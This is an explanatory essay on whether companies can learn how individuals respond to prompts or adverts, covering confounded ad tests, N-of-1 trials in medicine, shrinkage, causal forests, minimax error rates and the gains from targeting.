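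Divergent delivery can even make the worse advert look better. Braun and Schwartz imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants" and two adverts, one built on words and the other on numbers. The effects are in arbitrary units:

| | Words advert | Numbers advert |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of Quants among those who see it | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |

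The words advert works better on both groups. But Quants respond more to either advert, and the algorithm shows the numbers advert mostly to them, so the numbers advert wins the test. Adding a control group for each advert doesn't fix this, because it gives the correct effect of each advert only on the people the algorithm chose for it, and those people still differ between the adverts. An advertiser who relied on this test would pick the wrong generic message, and would also be wrong to conclude that Quants prefer numbers.

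In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is at Meta, Facebook's parent company, where four of the five authors work at least part-time. They compared the groups in each test on dozens of user characteristics. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22 per cent of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 tests of the kind that Gordon and colleagues used, which compare one advert with no advert, only 0.16 per cent were.

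Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and often useful, because an advertiser usually wants to know how an advert will do once the algorithm has found an audience for it. They show that advertisers can reduce it by giving both adverts the same budget, audience and placement, and by telling the system to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking likely buyers. They found no sign of imbalance in tests with the strictest settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests used those settings, and a search of two further years found only 17 more.

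The defence works for an advertiser choosing between campaigns, but not for anyone who wants to know which message would change a given person's behaviour. Researchers have often missed this distinction. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviews 133 published studies that used these tools and finds that most wrongly present the tests as randomised experiments. The same issue is behind a dispute over a well-known 2017 study of Facebook adverts matched to personality.

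### Learning to correct the records

The best evidence that confounded records can still be useful comes from *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026), by the same researchers who showed how badly adjustment fails. They treat each experiment as one example of how a campaign's records relate to its true effect, rather than trying to remove the confounding. A model learns that relationship from many experiments and predicts the effects of campaigns that had no control group.

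The model predicts how many extra purchases or other outcomes a campaign produces per dollar. It was trained on 2,226 results from 998 Facebook experiments. Its inputs include settings such as budget and target audience, and totals available once a campaign ends, such as the share of users who saw the advert and the share who bought. They also include *last-click attribution*, a common industry measure that credits a purchase to the last advert the buyer clicked, if the click fell within a set period such as seven days.

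PIE accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in measured effects between campaigns left out of its training (an R² of 0.88). Taking last-click figures at face value gave an R² of only 0.19, but PIE depends heavily on those figures. Its R² was 0.46 without them, and adding the seven-day last-click count alone raised it to 0.85.

This works because last-click figures are wrong in a fairly regular way. On average they overstate the true effect by a third, but campaigns with high last-click figures also tend to have large true effects, so the figures are still useful to someone who has checked them against known effects. The overstatement also varies in ways a model can learn, from about 20 per cent in e-commerce to 100 per cent in travel. Even confounding can help, because if the same unrecorded trait makes people click and buy, a campaign's click rate indicates what kind of people it reached.

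The corrections hold only for campaigns that resemble those in the training data. With 50 experimental results instead of the full set, R² fell to 0.37. It was 0.72 for advertisers absent from the training data, and only 0.60 when a model trained on 2019 campaigns was applied to those from 2020. Gordon and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to search engines, where people who click on an advert are often already looking for the product.

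PIE is a good answer to the claim that confounded data are useless, but it doesn't yet reveal anything about individuals. Gordon and colleagues say explicitly that it is not meant to identify "user-level causal parameters". The model needs training examples whose true effects are known, and an experiment on several million people provides one for a campaign. There is no such figure for Ana, because even sixty randomised occasions would give only a very rough estimate of the countdown's effect on her. An equivalent model for people would therefore learn mostly from noise. A company could build a better one only by first running long randomised trials on each of many users.

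## Learning from one person's own data

The company can avoid confounding by running an N-of-1 trial on Ana. But even an unbiased estimate can be very noisy, and with only one person to observe, the noise takes a long time to average out.

### How long it takes

Suppose the game makes five decisions about Ana every day, as many as the HeartSteps trials of walking prompts did. Each time, it flips a coin to decide whether to show her the countdown, then records how long she plays over the next hour. Her playing time also varies for reasons unrelated to the countdown. Let the standard deviation of this variation, s, be the unit for measuring effects, so s = 1. If that unit is ten minutes of play, an effect of 0.1 is one extra minute. The countdown's effect varies across users with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.1.

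After n decisions, the company subtracts Ana's average over the n/2 occasions without the countdown from her average over the n/2 occasions with it. Each average has a variance of s²/(n/2). The variances add up, so the difference has a variance of 4s²/n and a standard error of 2s/√n. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs a standard error of about δ/2.8, which means

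n ≈ 31.4 × s²/δ²

An effect of 0.1 therefore takes about 3,140 decisions, or some 630 days. An effect of 0.5 takes about 126 decisions, or 25 days.

The second figure is encouraging for the company only if some users have effects that large. If effects follow a bell curve around zero with a σ of about 0.1, about one user in 3.5 million has an effect of 0.5 or more. But σ would be about the same if the countdown had an effect of 0.5 on 4 per cent of users and none on the rest. Of every 100 users, a 25-day test would then pick out about three of the four who respond and, by chance, two or three of the 96 who don't.

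The company may not need statistical significance, because even a rough idea of who responds more could be profitable. *Reliability* measures how rough the idea is. Each user's estimate is the true effect plus an independent error, so the variance of the estimates is σ² + 4s²/n. The share of it that reflects real differences between users is

reliability = σ² / (σ² + 4s²/n)

With σ = 0.1 and s = 1, reliability reaches one half when 4/n equals 0.01, which takes 400 decisions, or 80 days. The last column of the table assumes that both effects and errors follow bell curves.

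| Time | Decisions | Standard error | Reliability | Chance of correctly placing a user above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 59% |
| 30 days | 150 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 67% |
| 80 days | 400 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1 year | 1,825 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 628 days | 3,140 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 89% |

After one week, the estimates for different users have a standard deviation of about 0.35. A company that treated these estimates as accurate would think its users differed three and a half times as much as they do.

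These figures are for a single lever and a user who doesn't change during the test. Testing many levers at once or over a long period makes the task harder.

Medical N-of-1 trials are usually much shorter. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* cites reviews in which the median trial had three treatment cycles, and reports finding no trial that had planned how precise one person's estimate would be. Three cycles are too few even to measure a patient's ordinary variation well. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, therefore recommends estimating that variation from all the patients together. According to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, the only ways to add statistical power with one participant are to add treatment periods or take more measurements in each period. Extra measurements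 help less if they share the same circumstances, as seven daily readings from one bad week do.

### Why one try of each treatment is not enough

Stephen Senn, a clinical trials statistician, has long argued that medicine mistakes this noise for individual response. In a 2014 talk, *Mastering variation*, he said that both sides of the debate over drug regulation were convinced that response to treatment is strongly personal, when "the truth is that nobody knows". His 2016 paper of the same name concludes that the belief lacks sound statistical evidence.

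*Response quality and variation* (Senn, 2017) uses simulated headaches to show how labels such as "responder" mislead. Suppose paracetamol shortens every headache by a quarter, and a doctor calls patients responders if their pain stops within two hours. A patient whose headache would have lasted two and a half hours now recovers in under two, while one whose headache would have lasted four hours takes three. Only the first patient counts as a responder, although the drug shortened both headaches by the same proportion. The labels may swap next month if the second patient has the shorter headache.

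*Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* makes a similar point with a simulated trial of 30 patients. Some patients on the drug improve more than others, but this may have nothing to do with the drug, because improvement also varies among patients on placebo. Ranking only the patients on the drug by improvement therefore doesn't show that it worked better for some than for others.

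Giving each person both treatments once doesn't solve the problem. Let D be the difference between Ana's outcome on one occasion with the countdown and on one without it. D is the sum of the average effect on all users, Ana's own lasting departure from that average, and chance. Across users its variance is

Var(D) = σ² + 2s²

In the running example this is 0.01 + 2 = 2.01, so real differences make up about 0.5 per cent of the variation. The company sees only the total, which could also be 2.01 if everyone responded identically and ordinary variation were slightly larger. Adding users makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't help separate real differences from ordinary variation.

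If the company makes the comparison twice for each user, it can separate lasting differences in response from chance. Chance differs between the two comparisons, but a user's lasting departure from the average effect doesn't, so the covariance between the first and second results is σ², the variance of those departures. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, recommend sets of N-of-1 trials for this reason. If the trials show that patients hardly differ in their response, there is little point in searching their genes for an explanation.

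Measuring how much people's responses differ takes much less data per person than finding out who responds. With two comparisons for each of about 300,000 users, the company could probably detect that σ is above zero. It would still know almost nothing about Ana's own response, because her four occasions give an estimate with a reliability of about 0.01.

Detailed logging doesn't count as repetition either. Senn (2019), in *To infinity and beyond*, warns that researchers who ignore where variation comes from can be "rich in data-points but poor in information". The game might record thousands of taps in one evening, but Ana's mood that evening could affect all of them.

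### The same meal twice

Companies sell personalised dietary advice based on continuous glucose monitors, sensors that track sugar levels under the skin. Customers learn which meals cause a large rise in their glucose so that they can avoid them. The advice depends on telling a person's response to a meal from noise, so it makes sense only if their responses to the same meal vary less than their responses to different meals.

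Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Imprecision nutrition?*, checked this with data from 30 adults without diabetes who had lived in a research clinic and eaten the same menu two weeks in a row. Two brands of glucose monitor recorded 1,056 pairs of responses to the same meal, usually exactly a week apart. The researchers measured how far glucose rose above its starting level over the two hours after each meal.

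Responses to repeated meals correlated only moderately, at 0.47 for one brand and 0.43 for the other. After allowing for the meal, lasting differences between people made up 31 per cent of the variation with the first brand and 14 per cent with the second. A person's responses to the same meal varied about as much as their responses to different meals. With the first brand, the standard deviation was 10.7 mg/dL for repeated meals, and 12.4 and 11.6 mg/dL for different meals in each of the two weeks.

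Advice based on a single test would have looked better than it was. In the first week, the third of meals with the smallest rises were 93 per cent below the average for all meals, but they were only 48 per cent below it when people ate them again. The worst third went from 99 per cent above average to 59 per cent above. This is *regression to the mean*. A meal usually ranks at the top or bottom partly because of luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test. Part of the remaining difference could be common to everyone, since some meals contain much less carbohydrate than others.

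Part of the noise came from the monitors, whose readings differed considerably from blood samples taken at the same time. When Hengist and colleagues used total glucose instead of the rise from the starting level, the share due to lasting differences between people went up to 57 and 23 per cent. *Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology* likewise reports that average glucose after a meal is more reproducible than the rise. Participants could also eat as much as they liked and have snacks, but restricting the analysis to pairs with similar intake barely changed the results.

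Hengist and colleagues suggest that this noise may be why randomised trials of personalised diets have found little or no advantage over general advice. They don't rule out individual responses to food, but they conclude that finding them would require averaging repeated measurements.

### Testing what people suspect about themselves

People might do better than a sensor because they have years of experience with their own bodies. Two trials tested beliefs that patients had formed from such experience.

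Paroxysmal atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, and many patients think they know what triggers it. *Individualized Studies of Triggers of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation*, by Marcus, Modrow and colleagues, reports the I-STOP-AFib trial, which randomly assigned patients either to test a trigger they suspected or just to record their episodes. Each week for six weeks, an app chose at random whether each tester should expose themselves to the trigger at some point or avoid it all week. The app then gave them the probability that the trigger affected their risk of an episode.

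Participants most often suspected caffeine, followed by alcohol and lack of sleep. They could test further triggers after the first, and 326 people completed 474 trials. *N-of-1 Randomized Trials* (Marcus, 2022) gives the pooled results. An odds ratio above 1 means that people reported more episodes with the trigger, and the brackets contain 95 per cent intervals.

| Suspected trigger | Trials | Odds ratio, as assigned | Odds ratio, when people followed instructions |
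|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 100 | 1.01 (0.68–1.45) | 0.95 (0.58–1.55) |
| Alcohol | 82 | 1.17 (0.81–1.72) | 1.77 (1.20–2.69) |
| Exercise | 75 | 1.05 (0.64–1.68) | 1.02 (0.50–1.95) |
| Lack of sleep | 66 | 1.03 (0.71–1.53) | – |
| Lying on the left side | 42 | 1.00 (0.51–2.09) | 0.81 (0.38–1.63) |
| Dehydration | 37 | 1.73 (0.61–4.06) | – |

No trigger had a clear effect in the comparison as assigned. Alcohol did when Marcus and colleagues counted only people who had followed their instructions, but that comparison loses some of the protection of randomisation, since people may have skipped a drink because they felt unwell. These results are averages with wide intervals, so caffeine could still be a trigger for some of the people who suspected it. But if most of them had been right about a strong trigger, the average should have been well above 1. Six weeks, about three with the trigger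 and three without, is too short to show whether it affects any one patient.

A later trial of coffee found an average effect in the opposite direction. *Caffeinated Coffee Consumption or Abstinence to Reduce Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) randomly assigned 200 coffee drinkers with a more persistent form of the condition to drink coffee or give up caffeine for six months after treatment to restore a normal rhythm. The irregular rhythm returned in 47 per cent of those who drank coffee and 64 per cent of those who abstained.

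In the I-STOP-AFib trial, testing triggers did not improve quality of life, the main outcome, although testers later reported 40 per cent fewer episodes than the other group. They may have learned what to avoid, or they may have noticed fewer episodes because they expected fewer. MDedge's *Alcoholic drinks stand out in novel trial exploring AFib triggers* reports that episodes recorded by a handheld heart monitor showed no apparent link to any trigger. The American College of Cardiology's *Individualized Studies of Triggers of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation* (2021), a summary with later updates, notes that over 15,755 days patients reported more episodes after sleeping badly, but the monitor didn't confirm a link. Many participants dropped out, and only 136 of the 251 people assigned to test triggers contributed to the main result, compared with 184 of the 248 others.

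The SAMSON trial tested whether statins, which lower cholesterol, caused the side effects that patients blamed on them. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects they found intolerable. Some had tried four or more different drugs or doses. Each participant received twelve monthly bottles in random order: four of statins, four of identical placebo tablets and four empty. They rated their symptoms every day from 0 to 100.

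The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on statins. Participants did feel worse when they took statins, but about 90 per cent of the increase also occurred with placebo. Harm that comes from expecting harm is called the *nocebo effect*. Neither the strength of the symptoms nor how fast they faded after someone stopped the tablets showed whether the tablets were statins or placebo.

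Howard and colleagues explain how people can experiment on themselves repeatedly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Patients tend to stop a drug when their symptoms are at their worst and likely to improve anyway, then restart it when they feel well and their symptoms are likely to worsen. Each cycle seems to confirm that the drug is to blame. A company that sends Ana an offer whenever she hasn't played for a few days would make the same mistake if it credited the offer every time she came back.

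Tests of levers also need a placebo. If Ana plays longer after the countdown than after no prompt, the cause may be the countdown or just the interruption. To tell which, the company needs to compare the countdown with a plain reminder.

Even a year of daily scores gave poor estimates for individuals. Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate the share of each participant's side effects that placebo reproduced. But some people had almost the same symptoms on statins as without tablets, or milder ones, so the calculation meant dividing by a number close to zero or below it. The average of the individual shares was 2.2, with a 95 per cent interval from −62 to 67. The 90 per cent figure came from pooling everyone's scores. The trial also doesn't rule out that some participants reacted to the statin itself. One person had extreme symptoms in two of three statin months and then withdrew.

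The results were useful to participants all the same. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again.

### Where individual differences were real

The best evidence for stable individual responses comes from a trial designed around Senn's argument. In *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs*, Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2023) gave 280 people with mildly raised blood pressure four common drugs in random order, and repeated two of them for each person. Neither patients nor staff knew which drug was in use. Each of the six periods lasted about eight weeks and ended with a day of automatic blood pressure readings. The analysis covered 1,468 periods in 270 people.

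Patients differed in which drug worked best for them by more than chance could explain, but only for certain pairs of drugs. The better drug varied considerably from patient to patient when lisinopril or candesartan was compared with amlodipine. Lisinopril and candesartan, which act on the same hormone system, were largely interchangeable.

Sundström and colleagues estimated that giving each patient the drug that worked best for them would lower systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by an extra 4.4 mm Hg on average. According to The Hospitalist, that estimate is relative to choosing randomly among the other drugs. PACE-CME's *Substantial variation in SBP response to common antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports a gain of 3.1 mm Hg over giving everyone lisinopril, the drug that worked best on average. That smaller gain is still worthwhile, since doubling the dose of a first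 drug typically achieves less.

But only a doctor who already knew each patient's best drug could obtain the full gain. The trial combined data from 270 people to establish that patients differ, but it had far less information about each of them. In the protocol, *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2018) assumed that a patient's blood pressure on the same drug varies between periods with a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg. If the true difference between two drugs varies across patients with a standard deviation of 7.5 mm Hg, then by the reliability formula a doctor would need about ten periods with one patient to reach a reliability of one half. At eight weeks each, that is more than a year and a half. The protocol describes repeating every comparison in one patient as "prohibitively long". Robert Carey, in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist,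 judged the findings "more theoretical than immediately practical".

Effects that appear within a day are much easier to study. Marcus also describes CRAVE, a trial in which healthy coffee drinkers got a text each evening telling them either to drink coffee or to avoid caffeine the next day. On coffee days they slept 36 minutes less on average and took about 1,060 more steps. People whose genes make them break down caffeine slowly lost more sleep than others. This difference between genetic groups doesn't show how any one person responds, but it involves a lasting trait with a known mechanism. Coffee therefore affects people differently, even though the patients in I-STOP-AFib seem mostly to have been wrong about what it did to their hearts.

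### From blood pressure to purchases and beliefs

An N-of-1 trial needs a stable condition, treatments that wear off quickly and an objective measure of success, according to *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials*. Some phone behaviour meets these requirements better than most diseases do. The game logs exactly how long Ana plays. It can show or withhold a prompt exactly as the coin flip determines, whereas people with atrial fibrillation had to decide whether to follow instructions. It also records five results a day, while the blood pressure trial got one every two months. Ana needn't know that she is in an experiment, so she can't form expectations about its results, although she does see the prompts.

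Purchases are just as easy to record but much rarer. At a purchase rate of 5 per cent, detecting an advertising effect of typical size in Ana alone would take about 130 years, even with five decisions a day. Purchases also affect one another. If Ana buys ten lives today, she has less reason to buy any tomorrow, whether or not she sees a prompt. The company can allow for this because it knows how many lives she has left, but it doesn't know what she has spent on other games.

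Beliefs are the least like blood pressure as outcomes to study in one person. No log records them directly, so a researcher has to ask, and the answers can have the same problems as self-reported heart episodes. Asking may also lead people to reconsider what they believe. The effect of an argument may never wear off, a difficulty that *Response heterogeneity* also raises for psychological therapies.

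A researcher could repeat a type of argument instead of a particular one. For example, a chatbot might discuss a different topic with Ana each day and choose at random between citing expert opinion and citing what her friends think. If she is consistently more open to one of these appeals, enough topics would reveal it. But she holds firmer views on some topics than on others, and some topics have better arguments available. These differences add to the ordinary variation s. If they doubled s, the number of conversations needed would quadruple. At one conversation a day, even an effect of half the original s would then take about 500 days to detect.

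## Learning about one person from data on many

Testing a prompt on Ana alone could take months or years, but the puzzle-game company has millions of other users. If it runs randomised tests on them, it can start with an estimate of the countdown's effect on people like Ana and correct it as her own results come in. How much time this saves depends on whether the company has recorded the characteristics that make people respond differently.

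### Combining Ana's results with other people's

Suppose the company has two estimates of the countdown's effect on Ana: the CATE for people with her recorded characteristics, m, and the result of her own N-of-1 trial, a. *Shrinkage* pulls her noisy result towards the figure for similar people:

combined estimate = w × a + (1 − w) × m

w = ω² / (ω² + 4s²/n)

As before, 4s²/n is the error variance of Ana's own result after n decisions, and ω is the standard deviation of true effects among people with the same record. If they all respond alike, ω is zero and the company should ignore Ana's own result. If they differ, the company should give her result more weight as it becomes more precise.

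In the running example, effects vary across all users with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01). Suppose recorded characteristics account for half of that variance, leaving ω² = 0.005, and the average effect on people like Ana is 0.12. After 30 days, Ana's trial estimates the effect at 0.5. That result gets a weight of only 0.16, so the combined estimate is 0.18. If her result were still 0.5 after a year, its weight would be 0.70 and the combined estimate 0.38.

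The table shows what share of the real variation in effects the combined estimate captures, assuming that the company knows every CATE exactly.

| Length of each user's own trial | Records explain none of the variation | Records explain a tenth | Records explain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 week | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 30 days | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 80 days | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
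| 1 year | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The company can learn as much from records that explain half of the variation as from 80 days of experiments on Ana, and it has those records on the first day. Records that explain a tenth are equivalent to about nine days of experiments. Without any experiments on Ana, the company can't do better than the top row, however many other users it studies.

Shrinkage reduces the average error, but it can badly understate the effect on unusual people. In the earlier case, the countdown has an effect of 0.5 on 4 per cent of users and none on the rest. If nothing on record distinguishes the two groups, the formula turns a personal result of 0.5 after 25 days into a combined estimate of 0.13. A company that knew effects came in only these two sizes would calculate a 67 per cent chance that this user responds, and an expected effect of 0.34. The results of thousands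 of other users can show how effects vary between people, so they help to interpret Ana's result even if none of those users resembles her.

### How a causal forest estimates a CATE

To get a CATE, the company has to decide who counts as similar to Ana. Sorting users by every recorded characteristic leaves hardly anyone in each group. A *causal forest* uses the data to choose which characteristics matter. Athey and colleagues used one in their study of students at the City University of New York, some of whom received extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. Applied to a randomised test of the countdown, the method works like this:

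1. Draw a random sample of users from the test.
2. Split the sample in two at whichever characteristic and cut-off make the countdown's estimated effect differ most between the two parts. The first split might separate people who have bought lives before from those who haven't.
3. Keep splitting each part in the same way until the groups reach a minimum size. The result is one tree.
4. Repeat this with new samples until there are 3,000 trees.
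5. Count how often each user lands in the same final group as Ana. If Ben does so in 900 trees and Chloe in 30, Ben counts for much more than Chloe.
6. Using these counts as weights, subtract the average spending of users who did not see the countdown from that of users who did.

The last step gives the estimate for Ana's characteristics x, where wᵢ is the weight of user i and Yᵢ is what that user spent:

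CATE(x) ≈ Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ (users who saw it) − Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ (users who did not)

The method also calculates each user's weight without using that user's own outcome. Otherwise the forest could group together people who saw the countdown and happened to spend a lot that week, making chance look like a large effect.

For the students in the 2017 experiment, the forest's estimated effects ranged from about 0 to 15 percentage points. These estimates exaggerated how much the effect differed between students. Across two years of experiments, a ten-point gap in predicted effects corresponded to a real gap of about 5.5 to 8 points. Athey and colleagues could check this only for groups, by comparing students who had and hadn't received reminders, because they couldn't observe the same student both with and without them.

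They also found that whether a student was still enrolled when the reminders went out separated strong from weak responders about as well as the forest's estimates did. This helps in deciding whom to remind, but it falls far short of identifying a causal lever for an individual student.

### How much data close matches require

Any method that relies on similar people involves a trade-off. If the company uses only the few people who closely resemble Ana, the estimate is noisy. Using a broader group reduces the noise but includes people who respond differently from her.

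Let h be the radius of the circle, d the number of characteristics and n the number of users. The circle then contains a number of people proportional to n × hᵈ, so the noise is proportional to 1/√(n × hᵈ). The error from including dissimilar people is about h^γ, where γ is the *smoothness* of the effect, meaning how gradually it changes from one kind of person to the next. A smoothness of 2 roughly means that it has no jumps or sharp corners. The best radius makes the two errors about equal, which gives

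error ≈ n^(−1/(2 + d/γ))

Kennedy, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation* that, if we assume only smoothness, there is a limit to how fast any method's worst-case error can shrink as the sample grows.

With 20 characteristics and a smoothness of 2, the error shrinks as n^(−1/12). To halve it, the company has to reduce the radius by a factor of √2, which shrinks the circle's volume by a factor of 1,024. It also needs four times as many people inside the circle to halve the noise, so it needs 4,096 times as much data in total. A company that started with a million users would need 4.1 billion, about half the world's population.

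| Characteristics that the effect may depend on | Extra data needed to halve the error, at smoothness 2 |
|---|---|
| None (one average effect) | 4 times |
| 1 | 6 times |
| 5 | 23 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times |

This limit comes from the shortage of close matches, which is separate from the fundamental problem of causal inference. The limit would apply even if the company could see both potential outcomes for every user.

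Old logs can require still more data, even if they contain every common cause. Kennedy and colleagues show that the error shrinks more slowly if the chance of seeing the prompt, and the outcome without it, change too abruptly from one kind of person to the next. If both have a smoothness of only 0.5 in the 20-characteristic example, halving the error takes 65,536 times as much data. Assigning the prompt by coin flip avoids this slowdown because everyone has the same chance of seeing it.

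Kennedy and colleagues consider the error for one particular kind of person, such as Ana. *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation* (Liu and Neykov, 2026) shows that averaging the error over all kinds of people gives the same rate, so the difficulty is not specific to Ana. The penalty for abrupt changes also starts at the same point. If the company wants every estimate to be accurate at once, the error grows by a factor that depends on the logarithm of n. For a million users and 20 characteristics, that factor is about 1.24, leaving constants aside. This stricter standard matters for finding levers because a company that picks out the users with the largest estimated effects is relying on the estimates most likely to be badly wrong.

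### When the effect is simpler than the person

These limits describe the worst case, and real effects may be much simpler. Kennedy and colleagues point out that a treatment's effect can be simple even if the behaviour it changes is complex. Ana's spending may depend on her income, her mood, her friends and the time of day, while the countdown's effect depends only on whether she has seen it before.

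If the effect depends on just two of the 20 characteristics and the company knows which two, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of 4,096 times as much. Finding out which ones matter also takes data, but the extra amount can be modest. In a linear model where only k of p recorded characteristics matter, standard methods can achieve an error of roughly √(k × log p / n). Going from 20 candidate characteristics to 20,000 then requires only about 3.3 times as much data for the same error. This is the best statistical argument for collecting thousands of variables about people, even though most will turn out to be irrelevant.

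This simplification works only if the effect really depends on just a few traits. If Ana's response depends on an unusual combination of many traits, a model limited to two of them will give a precise but wrong answer for her. Simplifying also can't recover a cause that the data don't record. Even a perfectly estimated conditional average treatment effect (CATE) can be consistent with an effect on a single person anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive.

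### Predicting behaviour or predicting response

To keep customers, companies often send offers to those most likely to leave. Eva Ascarza, a marketing researcher, tested this practice with two randomised experiments. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. She used each experiment's results to model how much the offer changed a customer's chance of leaving, given their characteristics and past behaviour.

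Ascarza then compared targeting customers by their predicted response with targeting them by their risk of leaving. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* that this comparison used simulations with data from the experiments, so the firms didn't have to run new campaigns. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, targeting by predicted response reduced the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with targeting by risk. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

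An offer can backfire by drawing attention to the decision. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes a campaign that recommended new pricing plans to subscribers. Some realised how much they were spending and cancelled. The campaign did the most harm among subscribers whose usage was erratic or falling and who often exceeded their allowance, and much less among those with steady, growing usage. A company that targeted only customers who seemed to be in trouble could have sent the recommendation to the people most likely to cancel because of it.

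In the student experiment, reminders in 2017 raised the share of students who applied on time from 37 to 43 per cent. Athey and colleagues estimated how much of that gain the university would have kept if it had reminded only half of the students, and compared different ways of choosing that half.

| Students who get the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to apply unprompted | Less than a third |
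| The half with the largest effects according to the causal forest | About 68% |
| The half with the largest effects according to a simple model | About 75% |

Students who were unlikely to apply were also hard to persuade, so reminding them first did worse than choosing students at random. The reminders worked best on students who were already fairly close to applying.

The simple model in the last row starts with a prediction of behaviour. It estimates each student's chance of applying without a reminder, p, and assumes that the reminder adds the same amount, β, to everyone's log-odds:

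log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p′ is the chance of applying with the reminder. With an invented β of 0.3, the reminder raises a 5 per cent chance by 1.6 points, a 50 per cent chance by 7.4 points and a 95 per cent chance by 1.2 points. The model therefore targets students in the middle.

With this approach, the experiment has to measure only one number, β, because records of ordinary behaviour can supply the rest. That makes it less noisy than the forest, although the two models' margins of error overlap. In simulations based on the same students, when Athey and colleagues made the differences in response three times as large, the simple model lost its advantage and the forest did best. A hybrid model that used both kinds of prediction did well in both cases, because it learned how far to shrink the forest's estimates.

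The simple model did well by leaving out most individual differences. It predicts the same response for any two students with the same chance of applying, even if one is forgetful and the other is afraid of the form. Its success suggests that with about 25,000 students, trying to learn more about each one added more noise than information.

### When differences are worth acting on

If the same prompt is best for everyone, even an accurate model of who responds more does not help choose between prompts. In *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, Shchetkina and Berman (2024) work out how much a company can gain by giving each person whichever of two messages works better for them.

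Suppose that message B beats message A by Δ on average. Let θ be the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between a person's outcomes under the two messages. If this difference follows a bell curve, the targeting gain is

gain = θ × φ(Δ/θ) − Δ × Φ(−Δ/θ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. If the messages do equally well on average, the gain is 0.40θ. If B leads by θ, the gain falls to 0.08θ, and if B leads by 2θ, it is less than 0.01θ. People differ just as much in all three cases, but in the last one B is already the right choice for nearly everyone.

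Shchetkina and Berman also break θ down into two parts:

θ = σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Here σ is how much outcomes vary between people who get the same message, and ρ is the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two messages. If some users of the game spend heavily whichever message they see and others never spend, σ is large but ρ is close to 1, so there is little to gain. This is a common trap with behavioural data, because the most obvious differences between people are often in how much they do something under any conditions.

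Shchetkina and Berman tested the model on two earlier experiments in which people received text messages encouraging them to get a flu vaccine. One involved Walmart pharmacy customers, and the other patients of two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. They trained five personalisation methods on 70 per cent of each dataset and evaluated them on the rest.

| | Walmart | Penn Medicine and Geisinger |
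|---|---|---|
| People | 689,693 | 74,811 |
| Different messages | 22 | 19 |
| Recorded characteristics | 12 | 22 |
| Vaccination rate with the best generic message | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Vaccination rate with the best personalisation method | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| Relative gain | 4% | 18% |

The health systems' experiment produced a larger gain than Walmart's, with about a ninth as many people. The main reason seems to be that the health systems had more relevant records, including whether patients had been vaccinated against flu before. When Shchetkina and Berman used only characteristics recorded in both experiments, their estimate of σ for the health systems fell from 0.267 to 0.089, close to Walmart's 0.078.

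The headline gains are probably somewhat too high, because they come from whichever of the five methods did best. The other four produced gains of 0 to 3 per cent at Walmart and 3 to 11 per cent at the health systems. The health systems' vaccination rates also have standard errors of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Still, all five methods did at least slightly better than the best generic message in both experiments.

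Other studies have had mixed results. Shchetkina and Berman cite some in which targeting more than doubled the outcome, and one in which it did between 31 per cent worse and 15 per cent better than the best generic policy, depending on the data available. In their own model, adding messages can reduce the gain from personalisation, because a new message may be good enough to suit almost everyone.

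### Good decisions from poor estimates

The task may be easier than this suggests for a company that only wants to make money. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost argue that good targeting doesn't require accurate estimates of effects. Suppose an offer is worth sending if it raises a customer's chance of buying by at least one percentage point. If the true effect is 5 points, an estimate of 20 still leads to the right decision. If the true effect is 2 points, an estimate of 0.5 leads to the wrong one, although its error is ten times smaller.

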